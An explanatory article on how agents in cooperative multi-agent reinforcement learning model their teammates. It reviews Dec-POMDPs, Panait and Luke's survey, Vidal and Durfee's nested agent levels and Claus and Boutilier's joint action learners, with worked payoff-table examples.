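# Learning models of teammates in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

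## What is a model of a teammate, and what is it for?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several agents can learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In the cooperative case, every agent receives the same reward, so their interests don't conflict. But whether an agent's action helps often depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, and the agent may have no way to ask. One remedy is for the agent to learn a teammate model, which is anything learned from its observations that predicts a teammate's actions, goals, abilities or type. The agent that learns the model, and whose learning the designer controls, is called the ego agent.

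In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it changes its behaviour to increase the total reward, called the return. Some algorithms, the best known being Q-learning, learn to estimate the return that follows each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of the actions directly.

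### The cooperative setting

The usual formal model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) gives the example of two robots pushing a box. Communicating takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so each must often decide what to do using only its own sensors.

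Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists the parts of the model. It has a set of agents and a set of possible world states. Each agent has its own set of actions and its own set of possible observations. A transition rule gives the probability of the next state once everyone has acted, and an observation rule gives the probability of each observation. A single reward function turns the state and the joint action into one number for the whole team. Either a horizon fixes the number of steps or a discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

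No agent sees the state directly, so remembering past observations helps. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history of observations (and, in most versions, of the agent's own past actions). Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. Modelling a teammate requires memory because a teammate's habits show up only over time.

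Memory makes the number of possible policies enormous. Over five steps, an agent with two actions and two possible observations can face 31 different histories, which allows 2³¹ deterministic policies, or about two billion. A team of two such agents has the square of that number. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best set of policies is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even for two agents. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve the problem, and any exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. The comparable problem for one agent with a partial view can be solved in exponential time.

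The task becomes much more manageable if the teammates' policies hold still. Everything the teammates do then becomes part of the environment, and the ego agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, whose hidden state, as Amato points out, consists of the state of the world plus the histories of the other agents. The solution to that problem is a best response: the policy that earns the highest expected reward with a given teammate. If $J(\pi, \pi')$ stands for the expected return when the ego agent follows $\pi$ and its teammate follows $\pi'$, then

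$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi') = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi').$$

A teammate is stationary if its policy does not change over the period of modelling. Teammates that are learning are non-stationary, so the same action in the same circumstances leads to different results as training goes on. This causes serious problems for simple methods. Q-learning provably converges for a single agent that sees the full state, but it may never converge when each member of a team runs it independently and treats the others as part of the environment. Amato considers it an open question which assumptions would guarantee convergence in that case. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) argues that treating teammates as outside noise makes the world look unstable each time they change policy, and that representing them separately from the physical surroundings could reduce the problem.

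Another difficulty remains even when everyone has stopped learning, because many tasks have several good solutions that are incompatible with each other. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if all teammates follow it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the examples of driving on the right and speaking a common language, and adds that conventions need not be equally good.

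Conventions can also give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) calculates how often plays should fail if players took hints only at face value. Plays by human pairs failed about 26 percentage points less often than predicted. Most of this gap is probably due to conventions that gave hints more than their literal meaning, though Fukushima and Puphal note that a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap.

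### Predict, then respond

Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes in some part of the observed history and returns a prediction about another agent. The ego agent uses the prediction to choose its own action, observes what happens, and updates the model. (Much of the early work concerned chess and similar games, so researchers often say "opponent modelling" even when the other agent is a partner.) Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that if designers could accurately predict how a human partner will act in any situation, coordinating with that person would reduce to learning a best response. Such predictions are hard to make because a best response may lead the pair into situations where nobody has yet observed the partner.

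What the model should predict depends on how the ego agent plans. A planner that simulates how the interaction might unfold can use predicted actions directly. A coarser prediction, such as "defensive", is enough if the ego agent has a prepared strategy for defensive partners. Predicting the teammate's goals and plans helps when the ego agent must plan many steps ahead. Predicting beliefs matters when a teammate acts on private information, as in Hanabi, where a player giving a hint needs some idea of what the other player already knows.

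A teammate's abilities matter too. Sriraman and colleagues describe a new chef who can either fit into a kitchen's existing division of labour or propose a better one, which works only if the other cooks have the skills for it. Many methods also use a set of types, which are hypothesised policies that a teammate may be following. The model is used to infer which type fits the teammate's observed behaviour.

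All of this needs evidence, which can be scarce. Albrecht and Stone assume that the modelling agent has some way to identify what others did. In robot soccer, even this requires inference, because a player must work out from the ball's movement that a pass took place. In the fully decentralised setting that Amato describes, an agent never sees its teammates' actions or observations, so any model of them would have to be based on their indirect effects.

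### A worked example

Two agents each choose left or right at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Teammate goes left | Teammate goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent goes left** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ego agent goes right** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose two agents can follow either of two conventions: both go left and earn 10, or both go right and earn 6. They earn 0 if they go different ways. If the ego agent predicts that its teammate will go left with probability $p$, it expects to earn $10p$ by going left and $6(1-p)$ by going right. Left is better when $10p > 6(1-p)$, that is, when $p > 0.375$.

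A more accurate prediction therefore changes the ego agent's choice only if it moves the estimate across that threshold. An ego agent that correctly raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 still goes left. Likewise, an error matters only if it changes the choice. Suppose the ego agent estimates a 0.4 probability that its teammate will go left, and so goes left itself. If the teammate always goes left, the estimate is off by 0.6, but the ego agent has still made the best choice. If the teammate always goes right, the estimate is off by only 0.4, but the ego agent gets 0 when it could have had 6. Prediction accuracy alone is thus a poor measure of how much a model helps.

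How much a model helps also depends on the mix of possible teammates. Say half of them always go left and half always go right. An ego agent that cannot tell them apart does best by always going left, which averages 5, while one that recognises each teammate averages 8. If nine in ten teammates go left, the averages are 9 and 9.6, so a model adds much less.

Now suppose the pair plays many rounds, and the teammate repeats whatever the ego agent did in the previous round. The two have settled on right and earn 6 a round. A model that only counts actions gives $p = 0$, and the best reply to that is to keep going right. But an ego agent that switches to left loses 6 once and gains 4 in every later round, so switching increases its total reward whenever at least three rounds remain. To work this out, the ego agent needs a model that predicts how the teammate will respond to a history, rather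 than one that gives a single number.

The copying teammate is stationary in the sense defined above, because its actions change but its rule does not. Albrecht and Stone note that usage varies, and some authors would call this teammate adaptive. Sriraman and colleagues argue that common training methods leave out such teammates. An agent that has practised only with partners fixed on one convention learns to go along with whatever its partner does, however poor, because it has never met a partner it could lead to a different convention.

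### Explicit and implicit modelling

Explicit modelling trains a component to predict the teammate. Implicit modelling trains the policy only for reward, so any information it holds about the teammate is learned as a by-product. *JaxAHT* (2026) describes a software library with examples of both. The implicit example is PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. The explicit examples are LIAM and MeLIBA, which extend PPO by giving the policy a latent representation as an extra input. This is a vector of numbers, computed by a neural network from observed behaviour, that summarises the teammate. *Dreaming Of Others* separates information about the teammate more strictly, in that one part of the network's internal vector is trained to reconstruct what the ego agent observes and another part is trained to predict the teammate's action probabilities.

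A policy without a separate model of its teammate can still adapt to that teammate if it has memory. Sriraman and colleagues train their agents with PPO and rely on a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of past steps, to infer the partner's strategy from the interaction.

Albrecht and Stone see advantages in both explicit and implicit modelling. Designers can inspect an explicit model and use it with different planners, while implicit modelling merges prediction with planning and may exploit what the two have in common. In the left-right game, an implicit learner needs to learn only whether its teammate's $p$ is above or below 0.375, without telling 0.5 from 0.9. If the reward for both going right rises to 12, however, the threshold moves to about 0.545. An ego agent with an explicit estimate of $p$ can then recompute its choice at once, but one that learned only "go left with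 this teammate" has to learn again.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) criticises both implicit and explicit modelling. It argues that implicit modelling gives the trained agents no explicit mechanism for adapting to policies they did not meet in training, and that a whole policy, which explicit modelling has to infer from a history, is a very large object to infer. The first criticism seems too strong for recurrent policies, which have a way to adapt, although nothing guarantees that it will work with unfamiliar partners.

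### When nobody needs to be guessed at

A designer who controls the whole team can avoid much of this by centralising both training and execution. One controller then receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action, so it has no teammates to predict. According to Amato, this requires something like fast, free and perfect communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. For example, five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions.

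Centralised training for decentralised execution is the more common arrangement. During training the algorithm may use any information, including the hidden state and the other agents' policies, and afterwards each agent acts on its own history. The agents still cannot see what their teammates are about to do, but their policies were trained together, so they are already coordinated and follow any shared conventions. Amato accordingly treats modelling other agents as a separate topic and leaves it out of the textbook. Modelling is most useful when the teammate was not part of the training, as in ad hoc teamwork, the problem of cooperating with previously unknown teammates without prior coordination.

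### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play and cross-play tests show whether an agent can coordinate only with its training partners or more widely. Self-play pairs an agent with the partner or copy it trained with, while cross-play pairs agents that trained separately. Researchers usually train several agents independently, let every pair play without further learning, and record the average returns in a matrix, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) follows this protocol.

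In the left-right game, the two can differ greatly. Two agents that learn together can end up at either convention. If each starts out going left less than 37.5% of the time, right is the better reply for both, and its advantage for each agent grows as the other goes right more often. Suppose one training run ends with both agents going left and another with both going right. The self-play scores are 10 and 6, but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), self-play training often produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents that trained together.

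Fukushima and Puphal point out, though, that a drop in score when an agent changes partners in cross-play shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where in the task it operated.

The drop is not inevitable. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained simulated drivers from five random starting points and then mixed them. Success rates and realism in cross-play stayed within the range of variation seen in self-play. So self-play training does not always produce private conventions, and how often it does must depend partly on how many incompatible solutions the task and the training method allow.

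## What did Panait and Luke conclude about modelling teammates?

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2005), Panait and Luke reviewed research on training cooperative teams from several communities that had worked largely separately, including reinforcement learning, robotics and evolutionary computation (which improves candidate solutions by selection and mutation). They gave teammate modelling about a page and were lukewarm about it. Models could help, but learners without them sometimes coordinated well, and an agent that started with wrong beliefs about its teammates could do worse than one with no model.

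Panait and Luke define cooperation more loosely than the shared reward of a Dec-POMDP. They count a problem as cooperative if the experimenter designed it to encourage cooperation, even if the agents receive different rewards or fail to cooperate. Some of the modelling studies they cite therefore concern markets, where each agent trades for its own benefit. These studies are weaker evidence about teams with a single shared reward.

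### One learner or several

Panait and Luke divide the field by the number of learners. In team learning, one learner searches for the behaviour of the whole team, while in concurrent learning several learners work at once, typically one per agent. Their running example is a group of robots that collect rock samples. A team learner adjusts every robot's behaviour and judges the result by the total number of samples. Concurrent learners each adjust one robot, so the designer must decide how much of the total to credit to each learner.

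A team learner, like the central controller in the previous section, has no teammates to predict, at least during training, but its search grows rapidly with the size of the team. Giving all the robots the same behaviour shrinks the search, but the learner then can't easily find a solution in which some scout while others carry. Concurrent learning splits the joint search into smaller ones, which helps most when the agents' jobs are fairly separate.

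The drawback is co-adaptation, which Panait and Luke describe in the 2003 draft of *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. One agent changes its behaviour to do better, the others notice the effects and change theirs, and this "moves the goalposts" for the first agent, whose new behaviour may no longer be appropriate. The agents may cycle through behaviours, act chaotically or settle into a balance that is not the best they could achieve.

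The left-right game from the previous section shows how this can happen even with a shared reward. Suppose the ego agent went left and its teammate went right, so both earned 0. If each then switches to match what the other did, they again go in different directions, and they can repeat this forever. Each switch would have been right if the other agent had not switched too.

Panait and Luke call it simplistic to treat teammates as part of a changing environment, because the teammates are adapting to the learner's own adaptation. As the learner adapts to its environment, it can change that environment and make its adaptation obsolete. This violates a basic assumption of most single-agent learning methods.

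### Credit, dynamics and models

Panait and Luke sort research on concurrent learning into three strands. One concerns credit assignment, or how to divide the team's reward among the learners. Global reward gives every agent the same amount, while local reward gives each agent only what it earned itself. Local reward discourages laziness but gives agents no reason to help each other. In their example, two robots reach a narrow bridge together, and if each receives credit only for its own deliveries, neither gains by letting the other cross first. They also describe experiments by Tucker Balch in which local reward worked better for foraging and global reward worked better for soccer.

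The study of learning dynamics concerns where co-adapting learners end up. Many methods lead to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In the left-right game, both agents going right is an equilibrium, although both would get a higher reward by going left. Panait and Luke complain that in much of the literature, reaching any equilibrium was considered enough. They cite Claus and Boutilier, who showed that agents may miss the best outcome even when they can see each other's actions.

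The remaining strand is teammate modelling, which Panait and Luke describe as learning about other agents to guess their behaviour and act accordingly. The strands overlap, though. Under dynamics, they describe an algorithm by Hu and Wellman in which each agent estimates the other agents' action values as well as its own, and uses the estimates to approximate what the others will do. They also put work by Nagayuki and colleagues there, in which agents approximate each other's policies directly. Both would count as agent modelling under the broad definition that Albrecht and Stone later used, so the page on teammate modelling leaves out some of the modelling work that the review covers.

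### How the early models worked

Several of the methods are Bayesian, so the agent starts with a degree of belief in each possible model and revises it as evidence comes in. In *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (1996), Boutilier studied fully cooperative agents that cannot directly observe each other's actions. Such an agent has to infer from the outcome what its teammate probably did. For example, a robot that pushes a heavy box and feels it move has some evidence that its teammate pushed too. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier later used a Bayesian method that also weighed what the agent might gain or lose by exploring.

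Suryadi and Gmytrasiewicz tried to learn teammates' beliefs, capabilities and preferences. An agent usually cannot identify the correct model, so their system stored several candidates, each with a probability of being correct given the behaviour so far. Suppose one candidate predicts that the teammate goes left 90% of the time, another predicts 20%, and the ego agent initially gives them equal probability. After it sees the teammate go left once, the probability of the first candidate rises to $0.9/(0.9+0.2)$, or about 82%. Averaging the two candidates' predictions with these weights gives a 77% chance that the teammate will go left next time.

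Modelling each teammate separately takes a lot of computation in a large team. Haynes and Sen instead had each agent assume that all the others were identical to itself, and used case-based learning, which reuses remembered situations, to handle exceptions. This assumption is reasonable if one designer has put the same program into every robot, but it is much riskier with strangers, because an agent will expect them to follow its own conventions.

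Some researchers used models of teammates to reduce communication rather than to choose better actions. In a system by Ohko and colleagues, an agent split its task into subtasks and announced them to all the other agents to find one that could do each subtask more easily. Once agents had learned what the others were good at, they could announce each subtask only to those likely to take it. Bui and colleagues used Bayesian learning to predict other agents' actions from their past actions, which reduced the number of messages needed.

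### Agents that model agents that model agents

If the ego agent and its teammate model each other, a complete prediction seems to require a model of the teammate's model of the ego agent, and so on without end. Panait and Luke address this regress with a hierarchy from Vidal and Durfee, in which an agent of level N models its teammates as agents of level N − 1, down to level 0.

Panait and Luke describe level 0 differently from the original source, and the difference affects the evidence. They write that a 0-level agent believes that none of its teammates is learning. Vidal and Durfee, in *Agents Learning about Agents* (1997), define a 0-level agent as one that cannot recognise that other agents exist. Such an agent has only a rule that maps each state of the world to its own action. A 1-level agent knows what each other agent will do in each state and what it should do itself given those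 actions. A 2-level agent also has a model of how the others choose, including what they expect everyone else to do.

An ego agent might estimate how often its teammate goes left and assume that this frequency will never change. By the original definition it is a 1-level agent, because it predicts another agent's actions, but by Panait and Luke's wording it could count as a 0-level agent. So when they report that 0-level agents did well, their definition alone doesn't show whether those agents had no models of their teammates or had models that assumed the teammates never learn.

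Vidal and Durfee also tried to work out when a model is worth having. They assumed that all agents can see the full state and everyone's actions, and that the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. With $|A|$ actions, $|W|$ states and $|R|$ possible reward values, a 1-level agent that watches another agent has to find the right rule among $|A|^{|W|}$ possibilities, while a 0-level agent that learns from its own rewards has to search $|R|^{|A||W|}$, because it must learn the reward for every action in every state.

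With three actions, ten states and two reward values, there are 59,049 possible rules for the other agent, whereas a 0-level agent learning from reward faces about a billion possibilities. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of these figures, so the 0-level agent needs a little less than twice as many. Learning about another agent can therefore be easier than learning what to do from reward alone, because each action the other agent takes is a labelled example of its rule.

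However, the comparison relies on the strong assumption that the 1-level agent already knows its best reply to whatever the others do. An accurate model of the others is of little use until the ego agent also knows how to respond. Vidal and Durfee acknowledge in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* (1998) that if agents at every level had to learn everything from scratch, the 0-level agents would learn much faster because they have much less to learn.

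They then let the target move. Let $e$ be the share of states in which an agent's rule is wrong. Each round of learning reduces this to $\lambda e$, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a faster learner. The other agents then change, which makes a fraction $v$ of the agent's correct choices wrong. In the long run, the error just after each change settles at

$$e = \frac{v}{1-\lambda(1-v)}.$$

The table applies this formula to a faster learner, with $\lambda = 0.6$, and a slower one, with $\lambda = 0.9$.

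| Share of correct choices that each change makes wrong ($v$) | Error of faster learner | Error of slower learner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Faster learning matters most when other agents change a moderate amount. It makes little difference when they barely change, because even the slower learner keeps up, or when they change so much that no learner can. If an agent with a model learns faster, as in the earlier comparison, the model should help most between these extremes. The formula is simplified because $v$ stays the same whatever the agent does, whereas co-adapting teammates change in response to the agent.

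Vidal and Durfee also proved that once every agent's behaviour has settled, all models deeper than level 0 become useless, because the agent can replace them with a rule from states to actions and still act the same way. Their proof relies on the best action in each state staying fixed, where "best" means the highest immediate payoff. It doesn't cover the teammate from the previous section that copies the ego agent's last move. Once such a pair has settled on right, both agents' rules have stopped changing, but a model of how the teammate would respond to a switch is still valuable.

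In their 1998 paper, Vidal and Durfee tested the hierarchy in a simulated market for information services. A buyer asks for bids, each seller names a price, and the buyer pays one of them before finding out how good the service is. A 0-level buyer learns the average value it has received at each price, without distinguishing between sellers, so if one seller provides a bad service, the buyer lowers its estimate for that price rather than for that seller. Vidal and Durfee found that deeper models usually helped, though sometimes barely noticeably, and that agents sometimes did better by ignoring imperfect or uninformative models. Price volatility helped predict how much agents would gain from deeper models. These agents were selfish, so part of the benefit of modelling others was protection against being cheated, which teammates with a shared reward don't need.

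### Two warnings

Panait and Luke first warn that modelling teammates may be unnecessary. In *Evaluating Concurrent Reinforcement Learners*, a two-page conference paper, Mundhe and Sen (2000) compared learning agents of levels 0, 1 and 2. Panait and Luke report that the 0-level learners performed very well, and suggest that some tasks therefore don't require teammate modelling. They cite, as support, work by Sen and colleagues in which two robots learned to push a box together although neither was aware that the other existed.

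The box-pushing result is the clearer of the two because it doesn't depend on what "0-level" means. It may occur because the box's position gives each robot much of the information it needs about the other, and a robot that learns how the box responds to its pushes has already taken its partner's habits into account. But a policy fitted to one partner in this way may fail with another. Both results show that agents can learn to coordinate with particular partners without modelling them, but not that they could do so with new partners.

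Panait and Luke also mention some evidence on the other side. In some experiments, 1-level agents modelled each other's action probabilities and developed a form of mutual trust. Milind Tambe also briefly discussed the benefits of tracking other agents' decisions recursively. Panait and Luke don't compare the sizes of these effects, and the studies' tasks differed too much for such a comparison to mean much.

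The second, more serious warning is that modelling other agents can do harm. Wellman and Hu, in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning* (1998), studied agents that exchange goods. In their set-up, ordinary competitive behaviour is a conjectural equilibrium, a state in which every agent's expectations come true and every agent responds optimally to them. They then introduced a more sophisticated agent that learned a model of how the others would respond to it. The system reliably converged to a conjectural equilibrium, but the agent's initial beliefs strongly affected which one. Depending on those beliefs, the agent could end up better or worse off than if it had never tried to model the others.

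The danger is that the agent's actions tend to make its expectations come true. This can also happen in the left-right game with the copying teammate. Suppose the ego agent models the teammate only as going left with some fixed probability. If its starting estimate is 0.3, it goes right, because left is the better choice only above 0.375. The teammate copies it, and from then on the ego agent only sees the teammate go right, which confirms its expectation. With a starting estimate of 0.4, the ego agent would have gone left, the teammate would have followed, and the pair would have scored 10 a round instead of 6. An agent with no model that tried each action for several rounds would have learned that left scores higher.

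More data of the same kind can't correct this error. The ego agent's predictions are accurate in both cases, but in the first it never sees how the teammate would respond if it went left. Wellman and Hu's result therefore seems to support exploration, and models that allow for a teammate's responses, more than it counts against modelling. Their own agent did model responses, though, and its results still depended heavily on its initial beliefs.

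Panait and Luke conclude that modelling may prevent agents from converging to optimal behaviour, which goes a little further than Wellman and Hu's experiment. Wellman and Hu asked whether the modelling agent itself was better off, in a setting where one trader's gain may be another's loss. The left-right example shows that the mechanism also applies to teams, but Wellman and Hu didn't measure how often it would harm a team.

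Panait and Luke report a similar conclusion from Hu and Wellman's *Online Learning about Other Agents in a Dynamic Multiagent System* (1998), which advises making as few assumptions as possible about the other agents' policies. This advice is hard to reconcile with the shortcut of treating every agent as a copy of oneself, and it also counts against building a deep hierarchy of models on guesses about how others reason.

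Elsewhere in the review, Panait and Luke argue that agents may learn better if they trust their teammates to share the goal of improving the team's performance, and that optimism about partners seems to work better than rationality alone. This advice is compatible with their other advice if the ego agent assumes a shared goal but no particular way of pursuing it. In the left-right game, a shared goal gives both agents a reason to prefer left, but it doesn't guarantee that a teammate used to going right will switch.

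### The teammates that the review left out

Panait and Luke excluded the case in which one agent learns while the behaviour of the others stays fixed. They regarded this as single-agent learning because there is only one learner and its results go into only one agent. They were formally right because fixed teammates can be treated as part of the environment, as the previous section explained.

But researchers on ad hoc teamwork later made this their standard set-up. One ego agent learns, and each teammate follows a fixed policy that the ego agent doesn't know in advance. Because the teammates don't adapt, the main difficulty is working out which policy each one is following quickly enough to use that knowledge. A teammate model is clearly useful for this. In concurrent learning, by contrast, two agents that train together for long enough may adjust to each other without a model, as the box-pushing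 robots did. The review's doubts about modelling therefore come mostly from settings where a model was less useful.

Panait and Luke mention fixed partners in one place, where they report Suematsu and Hayashi's objection to an algorithm that aims for a Nash equilibrium whatever the other agent does. Suematsu and Hayashi argue that if the other agent's policy is fixed, the learner may be unable to reach an equilibrium and would do better to look for its best response. They designed an algorithm to learn best responses to both fixed and adaptive agents.

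Panait and Luke also listed changing teams as an open problem, such as when agents fail, new agents join or an agent gains a new ability. They were surprised by how many papers involved only two agents, and noted that many experiments had no changing state and gave each agent only two or three actions. They expected the methods of the time to fail with dozens of agents, hidden information and many more actions. Evidence from such small problems could show that modelling teammates sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, but not which would happen more often in larger problems.

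Their account of co-adaptation has held up better, because it rests on an argument about what learning methods assume rather than on a few small experiments. Twelve years later, *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) still described the key challenge as learning a best response to agents that may also be adapting, so that the learning target moves.

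## What happens when agents predict teammates by counting their past actions?

The simplest model of a teammate is a count of its past actions. Fictitious play, a learning rule that George Brown proposed in 1949, predicts teammates' actions from this count alone. It applies when the same agents play the same game repeatedly, know the reward for every combination of actions, and see everyone's actions after each round.

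Before each round, the ego agent divides the number of times its teammate has chosen each action by the total number of rounds. It treats these frequencies as the teammate's policy and picks the action with the highest expected reward against them. Then it sees what the teammate actually did and adds one to that count. If $N(b)$ is the count for the teammate's action $b$ and $R(a,b)$ is the reward when the ego agent plays $a$, the rule is

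$$\hat p(b)=\frac{N(b)}{\sum_{b'}N(b')},\qquad a=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_b \hat p(b)\,R(a',b).$$

The counts can start above zero to represent an initial belief. *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) counts this initial belief as one observation. The first action the agent sees then moves its estimate halfway towards that action, while the hundredth moves it only about 1% of the way.

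The more actions an agent has counted, the more slowly its predictions adapt when a teammate changes behavior. In the left-right game, where matching on left gives a reward of 10 and matching on right gives 6, left is the better choice once the teammate goes left more than 37.5% of the time. An agent that has seen ten rights and no lefts needs to see seven lefts in a row before it switches, and one that has seen 1,000 rights needs 601.

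### Learning the rewards as well

Agents often don't know the rewards in advance. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied two ways for a team to learn them in a repeated game whose state never changes. Both use a simplified form of Q-learning in which each Q-value estimates only the immediate reward.

An independent learner ignores its teammates. After it plays $a$ and receives reward $r$, it updates one number:

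$$Q(a)\leftarrow Q(a)+\lambda\,(r-Q(a)).$$

The learning rate $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new reward moves the estimate. A joint action learner instead keeps a value for every combination of actions, so it has to see what its teammate did. It then weights those values by the frequencies from fictitious play to get an expected value for each of its own actions:

$$Q(a,b)\leftarrow Q(a,b)+\lambda\,(r-Q(a,b)),\qquad EV(a)=\sum_b Q(a,b)\,\hat p(b).$$

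With several teammates, the joint action learner multiplies their separate frequencies together, as if they chose independently. The resulting predictions can be wrong when their choices are correlated. If two teammates always go the same way, left half the time and right half the time, the product gives a 50% chance that they split up, which never happens. Claus and Boutilier acknowledge that learning itself can create such correlations. The learner also needs a table entry for every joint action. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) point out in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that seven agents with six actions each require $6^7$ values for each state, against 42 for independent learners.

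Both kinds of learner have to try actions that don't currently look best. Claus and Boutilier used Boltzmann exploration, which chooses an action with estimated value $V$ with probability proportional to $e^{V/T}$. A high temperature $T$ makes the choice nearly random, and lowering it over time makes the agent choose the action with the highest estimated value more often.

The first test was a game with two actions each, in which the agents received a reward of 10 if their actions matched and 0 otherwise. Both kinds of learner soon coordinated. The joint action learners were only slightly ahead after any given number of rounds, even though they had far more information. Their advantage was small because a joint action learner reduces this information to one number per action before it chooses, and that number is close to the average reward that an independent learner would have recorded for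 the same action.

### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier then made some mistakes expensive. In the penalty game, each agent has three actions, and $k$ is zero or negative.

| | Teammate plays first | Teammate plays middle | Teammate plays last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays first** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **Ego agent plays middle** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Ego agent plays last** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

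Suppose $k=-100$ and each agent thinks the other is equally likely to play any action. The first and last actions are then worth $(10+0-100)/3=-30$ each, and the middle action is worth $(0+2+0)/3\approx0.67$, so both agents play the middle action and earn 2.

The agents' counts then reinforce this choice. If each agent started with one imaginary observation of every action, then after seven rounds of the middle action it estimates a value of −9 for each outer action and 1.6 for the middle one. After 90 more rounds, the estimates are −0.9 and 1.96. The estimates for the outer actions rise toward 0 but never reach the middle action's, because playing an outer action against the middle one earns 0. A joint action learner can therefore keep playing the middle action even after it has learned both rewards of 10.

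If an agent expects its teammate to choose each of the three actions with equal probability, an outer action has a higher expected reward than the middle action only when $k$ is above −8. Claus and Boutilier varied $k$ between 0 and −100 and found that joint action learners became less likely to reach a reward of 10 as the penalty grew. They report the same general pattern for independent learners, and considered it virtually certain that agents would settle on the middle action when $k$ was −100.

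That last claim turns out to depend heavily on how the agents explore. Matignon and colleagues ran independent learners in the penalty game with $k=-100$, using 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds. In the trials below, the temperature started at 5,000 and fell at different speeds. (Starting at 500 or 100 instead made almost no difference at the one speed they tried.)

| Temperature multiplied each round by | Trials that ended at a reward of 10 |
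|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

Fast cooling stops exploration before the agents have tried enough combinations. The slowest schedule probably did worse than the one before it because the temperature was still about 12 when the trial ended, so the agents were still choosing partly at random. Agents with no teammate model can nearly always solve the penalty game if the schedule is well chosen. But the designer has to find that schedule by trial and error, and it may not suit another game.

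### The climbing game

In the climbing game, the best outcome is harder to reach. Agent A picks the column and agent B the row.

| | A plays first | A plays middle | A plays last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays first** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B plays middle** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B plays last** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If each agent expects the other to choose at random, A's three actions have expected payoffs of −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, and B's have −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Both therefore begin with their last action and earn 5. B can then raise the payoff to 6 by switching to its middle action, after which A can raise it to 7 by doing the same. Neither agent can then gain by changing its action alone. The agents in Claus and Boutilier's experiment made these switches and stayed at 7.

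If A relies on counts, it is slow to switch to the middle action, which becomes its better choice only when B's middle action makes up more than five-sixths of A's observations. If A has seen B play the last action 100 times, it must see B play the middle action more than 500 times before it switches. Claus and Boutilier regard this inertia as the main drawback of joint action learners. In early experiments, they had some success with beliefs based only on recent rounds, though they give no figures. With a memory of 20 rounds, A would need to see B's middle action only 17 times.

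No such path leads from 7 to 11, because an agent that tries its first action alone gets −30. If B is choosing between its first and middle actions, A should play its own first action only if it expects B to do the same more than about 77% of the time. A won't come to expect that while B keeps playing its middle action.

Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that both kinds of learner will almost surely settle on some equilibrium, and support it with an informal argument. The theorem requires that every agent keeps trying every action, that exploration still fades to zero, and that the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. It covers only repeated games without changing states, so it doesn't answer Amato's broader question about independent Q-learning. It also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium will be a good one. As exploration fades, each step along the way takes longer than the last,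 which limits the theorem's practical value in complicated games.

### Expecting the best of a teammate

A joint action learner's table does contain the information needed to find the best outcome. Claus and Boutilier tried to use it by changing how the agents explore. Let $\mathrm{MaxQ}(a)$ be the highest value in the table for action $a$, whatever the teammate does. A purely optimistic agent explores using $\mathrm{MaxQ}(a)$ and ignores its counts. A weighted version multiplies $\mathrm{MaxQ}(a)$ by the estimated probability that the teammate will play the matching action. A combined rule uses

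$$\rho\,\mathrm{MaxQ}(a)+(1-\rho)\,EV(a),$$

with $\rho=0.5$ in the experiment.

They tested these rules on the penalty game with $k=-10$. Agents using ordinary exploration sometimes ended at 10 and sometimes at 2. Pure optimism did badly because both outer actions appear to be worth 10 and the agents have no way to agree on one. If each agent picks between the two at random, they earn 10 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of 0. The weighted and combined rules both reached 10 every time because the agents could use the counts to settle on one action. The combined rule also earned more while the agents were learning.

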